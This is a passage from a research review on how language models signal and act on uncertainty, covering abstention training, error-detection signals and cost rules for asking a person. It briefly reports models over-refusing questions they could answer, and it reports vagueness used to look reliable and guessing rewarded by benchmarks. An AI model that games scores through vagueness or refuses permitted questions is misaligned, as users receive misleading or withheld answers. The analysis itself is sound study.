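- Correct answer: log(initial uncertainty ÷ remaining uncertainty) ÷ log(initial uncertainty ÷ smallest possible uncertainty)
- No answer: 0
- Wrong answer: −1

For dates, the initial uncertainty is 1,000 years and the smallest possible is one day. A correct year leaves one year of uncertainty, so it is worth log(1,000) ÷ log(365,000), or 0.54. For places, uncertainty is the number of cities still possible, starting from the 1,092 in the data. A correct country leaves about 32 cities and is worth 0.51.

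The formula applies to Systems D and E, the two imaginary systems that were each 40% confident in Einstein's full date of birth. System D was missing only the day, and System E was missing the month.

| Answer | Utility if correct | Confidence needed to beat abstaining | Expected utility, System D | Expected utility, System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1.00 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| March 1879 | 0.73 | 58% | **0.47** | −0.27 |
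| 1879 | 0.54 | 65% | 0.39 | **0.39** |

System D should answer "March 1879" and System E should answer "1879". Broader answers need more confidence because they gain fewer points when right but lose just as many when wrong. A model that names only the century must be at least 85% sure to do better than not answering.

#### What training changed

Ellinger and Groh tested the models on people who did not appear in the training examples. In the table, utility is multiplied by 100.

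| Model (parameters) | Accuracy on dates | Utility on dates | Accuracy on places | Utility on places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion) | 13.8% → 56.0% | −73.5 → 3.5 | 31.1% → 47.6% | −34.1 → 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 38.4% → 69.5% | −23.8 → 29.6 | 44.1% → 31.9% | −12.0 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 61.0% → 70.1% | 20.0 → 37.5 | 40.2% → 65.4% | −19.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 50.0% → 62.6% | −2.6 → 15.5 | 59.4% → 61.0% | 19.2 → 16.5 |

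Training improved both measures on dates for every model. Before training, Gemma answered that the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, four days after the actual date. After training, it answered "April 1991", which is correct. On places, Ministral gave fewer correct answers after training, but its utility rose because it also made fewer errors.

A control experiment suggests that agreement between responses caused the improvement. Ellinger and Groh trained LFM2.5 on single responses, rewritten without changing the level of detail, and it did slightly worse than the untrained model. Training on the same questions with values that responses agreed on raised its accuracy on dates from 14% to 58%.

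DRAG's utility on places was 16.6 for Ministral and 18.0 for Qwen. Both scores were higher than training achieved, though the difference for Qwen was within the margin of error. But DRAG needed 20 responses for each question, while the trained models needed one.

### A fixed level of detail is hard to beat

A model that adapts the precision of its answers should do better than one that always stops at the same level of detail. To test this, Ellinger and Groh took the untrained models' answers and removed any detail beyond a fixed level, such as the year. For each model, they used the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions. This favoured the fixed level, because a developer would have to choose the level without seeing those questions.

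| Model | Fixed level for dates | Accuracy, fixed level | Accuracy, trained | Utility, fixed level | Utility, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | Century | 87.1% | 56.0% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 | Year | 74.5% | 69.5% | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Year | 84.0% | 70.1% | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 | Year | 83.3% | 62.6% | 29.9 | 15.5 |

The fixed level had the highest accuracy on dates for all four models. Training gave the three smaller models higher utility, but the difference was clear only for Ministral. It was negligible for LFM2.5 and within the margin of error for Qwen. On places, training clearly beat the fixed level for LFM2.5 and Qwen.

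For Gemma, shortening every date to the year gave almost twice the utility that training did. On places, the best fixed level was the city, which left Gemma's answers almost unchanged, and training did no better. When Ellinger and Groh told the untrained Gemma to give a broader answer if it was unsure of the details, its utility on places rose from 19.2 to 33.0. The same instruction barely helped LFM2.5 and made Ministral worse.

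Gemma's problems were more serious on new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Before training, it answered 25% correctly and 24% incorrectly, and abstained on 51%. After training, it answered 36% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and abstained on 3%. Ellinger and Groh compared its responses before and after training, ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. The untrained model's response was better in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

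The training examples are a likely explanation. Gemma's responses about famous people usually agreed with one another, so only 2% of its date and place targets were "I don't know", which gave it little practice at abstaining. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 16 of 20 responses to agree may also have encouraged it to answer too readily. On their development questions, Gemma's date targets had a utility of 26 with this rule and 36 when all 20 responses had to agree. They did not retrain the model with the stricter rule, so it is unclear whether doing so would have preserved its abstentions.

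### Vagueness as a way to look reliable

Any model can make fewer errors by saying less. LFM2.5 was right about 87% of dates when it gave only the century, but its utility was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at a chosen level of confidence. At a high level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a claim that his birthday was not a common one, which is hard to refute but almost useless. Their scoring did not penalise generality, so it could count such a claim as a success.

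Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use vagueness in this way to make a weak system appear trustworthy. They recommend reporting both how much detail a system keeps and how often its claims are supported.

Measures of informativeness discourage vagueness by giving broader answers less credit, but the result depends on how they treat errors. GRANOLA QA's informativeness measure scores both wrong answers and abstentions as 0, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it. When Ellinger and Groh removed their penalty for errors, training lowered the score on places for all four models, including a drop from 30.8 to 17.8 for LFM2.5. Whether training helped therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use.

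Ellinger and Groh also compared the model's answers with a generic answer for each kind of question, such as "was written by an author" for a book. After training, Qwen gave a correct and more informative answer to 33% of the new kinds of question, up from 20%. For another 19%, its answer was correct but no more informative than the generic one, so more than a third of its correct answers added nothing to what the question already implied.

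Ellinger and Groh found that training made answers less specific more often on the questions where each untrained model had been least confident than on those where it had been most confident. This held for all three collections of new questions. The odds of an answer becoming less specific were 11 times higher for Qwen in the strongest case, but only 1.3 times higher for LFM2.5 in the weakest.

### Errors that every sample repeats

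Methods that look for agreement rely on a model's errors varying. When Ellinger and Groh asked Gemma 20 times when the chemist Harold Urey was born, all 20 responses gave the year as 1898, but he was born in 1893. Training changed Gemma's answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which is less specific and still wrong. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but nothing in the responses indicated that the model should give only the decade.

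Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied consistent errors of this kind, in which 15 further samples all repeat the model's original wrong answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since consistent errors show no disagreement to detect. But detectors that used the model's internal activity also did worse on consistent errors.

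In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the same learned association can produce both correct and incorrect answers. For example, a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago can help a model answer correctly that he studied there, but it can also lead the model to answer incorrectly that he was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the model was relying on something it had learned about the person.

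Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. For a version of Llama 3, detectors separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not rely on such associations. A model trained to refuse also handled the associated errors less well, refusing only 33% of the questions behind them, compared with 82% for the unassociated errors.

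False associations were also more common for well-known subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about the most popular. A model may therefore be least able to detect its errors about the people and places that users ask about most.

A second model can sometimes expose these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. They therefore trained a detector that also used the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. On a set of science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The improvement came from information outside the first model, which more sampling from that model could not have supplied.

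## Do current models signal their ignorance reliably?

A language model can hedge, search or ask for help at the right time only if some signal differs between its right and wrong answers. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the agreement among its repeated answers, the activity inside its network and the confidence it expresses. All four give some information about errors, but each misses many. The hedges a model adds unprompted are among the weakest signals, and they are the only ones most users see.

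### How researchers obtain the four signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model writes Einstein's birthplace, Ulm, as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. Researchers often use the logarithm of this figure, the log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order.

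The model computes these numbers anyway, so using them takes no extra computation. But they measure the probability of one particular wording, so a model that is sure of the city may still divide its probability between "Ulm" and "the city of Ulm", which makes it look less certain than it is. Outsiders also can't always get the numbers. *Wrong with Confidence* queried five models through a cloud service that left the log-probability fields empty, so it had to judge uncertainty from the text.

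Agreement between samples avoids the problem of wording, because researchers group the repeated answers by meaning. Suppose seven of ten answers name Ulm, two name Munich and one names Berlin. A measure called semantic entropy summarises the disagreement:

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits

If all ten answers named Ulm, the entropy would be 0. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and sampling can't detect the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

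Reading a model's internal activations requires access to the network itself. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers collect hidden states from answers they have marked right or wrong, then train a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart.

Researchers can study a model's stated confidence without special access to the model. They can ask it for a figure, such as "90%", or look for hedges it adds unprompted, such as "I think". But a stated figure can change for irrelevant reasons. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small models how likely an event was, then asked again after adding how bad each possible mistake would be. The models changed their probabilities even though the evidence was the same.

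### What hidden states add

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested a simple way to read correctness from hidden states, using only 50 questions with known answers:

1. Give the network each question with its correct answer attached, then with each of several wrong answers.
2. Record the hidden state of the last token, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network's layers.
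3. Subtract the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the one for the correct answer, then average the differences over the 50 questions. The result is a direction that leads from wrong answers towards right ones.
4. Score a new answer by how far its hidden state lies in that direction.

The comparison with wrong answers was essential. Subtracting the hidden state of the question without an answer instead gave a direction that mostly captured the presence of an answer, right or wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, choosing by log-probability gave Gemma 2 2B 44.4% accuracy. Using the direction from the unanswered questions lowered this to 27.6%, while using the direction from step 3 raised it to 66.5%.

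The direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for log-probability, but it used 50 labelled examples and log-probability used none. The advantage is also uncertain because the paper appears under another title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

The direction also depends on the type of question. A direction learned from science questions beat log-probability by 6 to 20 percentage points on related exam subjects, but it failed on questions about common misconceptions. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit for trained classifiers, which detected errors well but carried over only to tasks that need similar skills. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of every kind of question users might ask, which is a lot to collect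 for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Familiar subjects look like known facts

Cheang and colleagues trace false associations, such as Obama being born in Chicago, to the way a model recalls facts. Early layers gather what the model has learned about the person named, middle layers pass this to the end of the sentence, and upper layers select an answer. These steps look much the same whether the answer is true or false, so internal signals mostly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. When the name is unfamiliar, much less information flows, and the model spreads its probability over many possible answers.

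One of several signals compared on Llama 3 8B was the average monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure of fame that requires no access to the model.

| Signal | AUROC, errors without a learned association | AUROC, errors from a false association |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
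| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views did as well as the model's token probabilities. In this test, much of the information in token probabilities may therefore be about how obscure the subject is, which a developer could learn without consulting the model. Hidden states contain more information, but their advantage is small for unassociated errors.

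These signals are poor at detecting false associations, which caused 16% of the model's errors (1,406 of 8,787) and almost three in ten of its errors about the most-viewed subjects.

After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse the questions that had led to its unassociated errors, it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. These results come from fill-in-the-blank questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

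The table below compares the main measurements. The agreement figure of 0.79 comes from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whom Yona and colleagues cite.

| Signal | Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Armstrong and colleagues, 2026, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | 0.58 |
| Token probability | Cheang and colleagues, 2025, Llama 3 8B | 0.49 to 0.86, depending on the type of error |
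| Agreement between samples | Farquhar and colleagues, 2024, average over 30 combinations of model and task | 0.79 |
| Agreement between samples | Tan and colleagues, 2025 | 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary, 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeat |
| Hidden states | Armstrong and colleagues, 2026 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states (last token) | Cheang and colleagues, 2025, Llama 3 8B | 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the type of error |
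| Unprompted hedges | *Wrong with Confidence*, 2026, five open models | 0.56 |

The tests used different questions and models, so small differences between rows mean little. The type of error often matters more than the choice of signal. The table omits confidence that a model states on request, which can work better than unprompted hedging. When Goren and colleagues edited biographies claim by claim, stated confidence gave better results than the models' internal probabilities.

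### More facts, but little more awareness

A model can become more accurate by learning more facts or by getting better at recognising which facts it lacks. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions, at least for models without search tools, has come from learning more facts. They conjecture that recognising missing facts is much harder because models may lack the information needed to tell their errors from their correct answers.

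In reported results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answered almost everything and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors did so by refusing many questions, including some they could have answered correctly. No model had both many correct answers and a low error rate.

They also collected published AUROC figures for realistic factual questions, most of which fell between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. To show what these figures mean in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and calculated how many correct answers it must withhold to bring its errors down to 5%.

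| AUROC | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

Suppose the model with an AUROC of 0.71 receives 1,000 questions and would answer 750 correctly. If it withholds 52% of those correct answers, it gives the other 360. The simulation's 5% target seems to refer to all 1,000 questions, because typical bell-shaped distributions of confidence then reproduce its figures almost exactly. On that reading, the model also gives about 50 wrong answers, so it leaves about 590 questions unanswered and 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Cutting the error rate among those answers to 5% would require withholding many more answers.

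Yona and colleagues call this loss a utility tax and suggest that companies are often unwilling to accept it. They recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of errors against correct answers retained, because a developer can always report fewer errors by making a model refuse more often. Only a better curve shows that the model has become better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers.

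An experiment they cite supports their conjecture. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to report their own misconduct, which worked for deliberate violations but not for factual errors, as expected if nothing inside the model marks those answers as wrong. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that progress on detection might stall, because consistent errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors in larger models.

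Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that language models can't avoid all hallucinations. For instance, Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed that a calibrated model must sometimes invent facts when it produces statements that it can't infer from other information it has learned. But a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid those statements, and the proof doesn't limit how well a model can detect its errors, as measured by AUROC.

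Critics can reply that models do represent truth internally and that researchers only need better probes. Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact, and the failure of probes to carry over between types of question supports their doubt. But the AUROC figures they collected include models as old as GPT-4. The figures show that awareness lagged behind knowledge in the models tested, but not that it must do so in every later model.

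### Most wrong answers carry no hedge

Ordinary users don't see hidden states or repeated samples, so they depend on how an answer is worded. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with the subject left out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers, which prevented them from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

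A sensible reply to the incomplete version is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

| Model | Asked or refused (incomplete questions) | Error rate, complete questions | Error rate, incomplete questions | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
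| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The error rates count only the questions that the models answered. Among all questions, the share that ended in a wrong answer was 38.5% for complete questions and 34.5% for incomplete ones, while the share that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. So although the models asked for clarification fairly often, users would have seen almost as many wrong answers to incomplete questions as to complete ones.

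Hedges carried a little information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Ranking answers on three levels, from hedged to assertive, gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Ignoring every hedged answer would have lowered a user's error rate only from 44% to 40%.

The models also didn't hedge clearly more often when they had to guess what the user meant. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A reply such as "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" would have let the user spot a misunderstanding at once.

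The set-up may have discouraged caution, because the researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Some of the incomplete questions also still contained strong clues to the answer. These choices could have changed the exact rates, but unprompted wording would be a reliable signal only if they had suppressed a lot of hedging.

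### Answers that change from day to day

Commercial chatbots have related problems. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers judged the answers on factual accuracy, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

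Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave materially different answers to the same question. When rules differed between the four UK nations, several chatbots gave one answer as though it applied everywhere.

These failures correspond to different gaps. Repeated sampling can detect when a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, but a user who asks only once won't see the disagreement. Outdated information is harder to detect this way, because a model that learned a rule before the rule changed may repeat the old version every time. When rules vary by nation and the user hasn't said where they live, the chatbot should ask or give the answer for each nation.

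Full Fact's benchmark has only 22 questions, so it can show that such failures happen but can't estimate how often they happen in general use. It does test how models answer the same question over time, which most benchmarks miss because researchers usually ask each question only once or within a short period.

### Why models guess

Developers often judge models by the share of questions they answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose a model is 20% confident in each of 100 answers. Its expected score is 20 points if it guesses every time and zero if it always says "I don't know".

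A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points and a correct one earns 1, the expected score for an answer with probability *p* of being correct is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so the model should decline below that point. More generally, a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) makes it worth answering only when confidence exceeds *t*. A developer can therefore choose the penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do.

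Even people who study abstention can mistake it for a wrong answer. The raters for *Wrong with Confidence* labelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers, contrary to their own scoring rules. Both raters made this mistake on all 19 such replies in a sample they both scored, so checking their agreement did not reveal it. The researchers later reviewed the labels with help from an AI system and reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

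Better grading can make a model more likely to abstain, but the model still needs a signal of when to do so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of this signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes a circuit, a group of connected internal features, that makes the model decline to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, features for familiar entities suppress the circuit and let it answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

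The researchers tested this explanation by activating the features for familiar entities while asking about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. They suggest the same thing can happen naturally when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. The circuit responds to how familiar the person is, so it can switch off too early. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors about familiar subjects look like correct recall.

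Training models to reason at length may make them more likely to guess when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Yona and colleagues suggest that such training rewards a model for completing its chain of reasoning, so it justifies a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than other models but hallucinate more, so a model can have a better signal of its uncertainty and still be less likely to abstain.

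### Making hedges match the model's own uncertainty

Since models can't reliably identify their errors, Yona and colleagues propose a more modest goal called faithful uncertainty. A model meets this goal if the uncertainty it expresses in words matches its intrinsic uncertainty, which is how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again. For example, it should say "I'm confident" only when it would give the same answer again.

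This goal is easier to reach than detecting every error because judging whether a hedge is faithful requires only information inside the model. Faithful hedging also avoids much of the utility tax. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. It could avoid the 40 errors only by withholding all 100 answers, including the 60 correct ones. If it instead marks every answer as uncertain, the user still gets the 60 correct answers and knows to check all 100.

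A model would probably give users much better warnings if its wording reflected how consistent its answers were across samples. Unprompted hedges had an AUROC of 0.56 in the five-model study, while agreement between samples averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, although the two studies used different questions and models.

Faithful wording would not expose errors that a model makes consistently. A faithful version of Gemma 4, for example, would still confidently state the wrong birth year for Harold Urey. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can fix. They also propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Under that definition, a model could appear to improve just by hedging its wrong answers, so researchers should also keep reporting plain error rates.

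#### Training for faithful uncertainty

Training a model to be faithful is difficult because the right hedge depends on what that model knows. If a developer writes a training example with the answer "I don't know" for a question the model can answer, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have. The examples also go out of date as training changes what the model knows. Ellinger and Groh partly avoided this problem by building most of their targets from each model's own repeated answers, though their largest model still became too likely to answer new kinds of question.

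Later training can also weaken a model's signal of its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models are often well calibrated after they learn to predict text but become overconfident when developers train them to follow instructions and satisfy users. They therefore call for training methods that preserve the original signal.

Researchers have tried to get models to express their uncertainty faithfully with methods such as special prompts, training on examples and direct changes to a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the same purpose.

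### Learning to notice what is missing

Even a faithful hedge may not show what kind of information is missing. Yamin and colleagues show that even small models can learn to identify the kind of missing information in simple cases. In one of their examples, a model must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

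The researchers then removed one or both costs from half of the cases. No threshold exists unless both costs are given, so in these cases the model should state its probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one stating how many minutes the intervention takes, so that the models couldn't use text length as a clue.

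After training, the models learned to identify which cost was missing, but they made worse decisions when nothing was missing. The researchers therefore combined two trained models, one that checks whether a case is complete and reports anything missing, and another that decides the complete cases. The combination gave the best overall results for five of the six models they tested.

The task was simpler than most real ones because only two pieces of information could be missing, and the models had trained on examples of both. A model answering open-ended questions has no fixed list of what could be missing.

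## When is it worth gathering more data or asking a person?

Asking takes time and may still produce a wrong answer, so a system should ask only when it expects fewer errors to save more than the question costs. C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in 1957 for pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed pages, and developed it further in a 1970 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machine can reject an input, which sends it to be rescanned or to a person for inspection. It should do so when its highest class probability is below 1 − *t*, where

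*t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of a right answer) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 10 for a wrong one and 1 for a rejection, then *t* is 0.1 and the machine should reject any input when it is less than 90% confident. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never reject if the penalty for a rejection is more than half the penalty for an error.

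In the 1970 paper, Chow also proved that a developer can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone, without checking any answers. When the developer tightens the threshold *t* slightly, the machine newly rejects inputs with an error probability of about *t*. Adding up the expected errors on these inputs over all thresholds gives the error rate. This requires accurate probabilities, so a gap between the calculated and real error rates shows that the probabilities are inaccurate.

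The rule also applies when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that a system should abstain when even its best answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose a mole has a 5% chance of being a melanoma, and the losses are 100 for missing a melanoma, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for referring the patient. Answering "benign" has an expected loss of 5, and answering "melanoma" has one of 9.5. The system should therefore refer the patient, even though it is 95% sure that the mole is benign.

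### The person may also be wrong

Chow's rule gives rejection a fixed cost, but a person who takes over a case can make mistakes too. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 10 and asking costs 1, and that the person is right 95% of the time. If the system's confidence is *p*, the expected costs are:

- Answering = 10 × (1 − *p*)
- Asking = 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 1.5

Asking has the lower expected loss when 10 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1.5, or when *p* is below 0.85. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 2 = 3, and the threshold falls to 0.70.

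| System's confidence | Cost of answering | Cost of asking (person 95% right) | Cost of asking (person 80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In general, the system should ask when its confidence is below the person's accuracy minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If an error costs 10 and a question costs 1, a system with 75% confidence should not consult a person who is right 80% of the time, because the improvement is worth only 0.5. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users' preferences, proves an equivalent rule under the assumption that the person is equally reliable on every case.

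The calculation also assumes that the system adopts the person's answer unchanged. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, point out that an inaccurate expert can still be worth consulting if the errors are predictable. For example, if a weather forecaster is always three degrees too high, a system can subtract three and get the right temperature. Their method learns such corrections while it decides which answers to request. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers as given.

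### How overconfidence keeps a system from asking

The rule uses the system's true chance of being right, but the system has only an estimate. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 70% of them right. It calculates an expected loss of 1 for each answer, compared with 1.5 for asking the more reliable person, so it never asks. Its 300 errors produce a total loss of 3,000, while asking every time would have produced a loss of 1,500.

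An inaccurate score does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the system had reported 80%, it would still have been overconfident, but it would have asked. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, under which a threshold of 0.8 leads to the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps because nobody has exact probabilities in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. A developer can focus on checking the accuracy of answers scored near the threshold and looking for errors among those scored well above it.

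Underconfidence instead leads to unnecessary questions. A system that reports 80% confidence when it is right 95% of the time incurs a loss of 1.5 by asking, to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 from answering.

### What a particular question is worth

A threshold tells a system when to seek help but not what to ask. For that, decision theorists use the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models with this formula:

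Net value of a question = expected value of the best action after hearing the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose an agent is booking a flight to London. It estimates a 60% chance that the user wants the morning flight and a 40% chance that they want the evening one. The right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. If the agent books the morning flight now, the expected value is 6. If it asks, it will book the right flight either way, for a value of 10. Asking adds 4, so it is worthwhile if the inconvenience of the question counts as 1.

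The agent may be even less certain whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat. But if both flights have both kinds of seat and passengers choose at check-in, the answer can't change the booking, so there is no value in asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that information has no positive value if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its possible actions are. Permission matters because an agent that is almost certain what the user wants may still need consent before it pays.

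A system that only tries to reduce its uncertainty could therefore ask about the seat. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that maximises the value of information with a variant that maximises the amount. It also shows one way to penalise questions by length. Messages within a word limit carry no penalty, and beyond that limit the penalty rises steadily until the message is twice as long as the limit.

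People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask clarification questions when acting without asking risks a much worse result than they could achieve if they knew everything relevant. On this account, uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

### Choosing between a search and a question

The best source of help depends on what the system is missing. It should search if it lacks a fact and ask for clarification if the task is ambiguous. If a classifier has barely learned a category, neither will help much with the next example of that category, and the developers need new labelled examples.

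Often the agent doesn't know which kind of gap it faces. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that buys supplies for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The figure may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Every failed search makes it less likely that the figure is there at all:

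| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |

A search costs 0.1. Once the agent has sent its question, a successful search saves 3 on average, made up of 1 for the manager's effort in answering and 1 for each of the two periods the agent would otherwise expect to wait. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.1 ÷ 3, or 3.3%. The chance falls below that after five failures, so the agent should stop then. When to send the question depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If it costs 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches.

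An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. In another example, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a single search will show whether they do. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask the manager only if it finds nothing. But if it still has prices to calculate, it should ask at once, because the manager can reply while it works, whereas a search would delay the calculation. Asking at once raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, so asking few questions does not by itself show that an agent is good.

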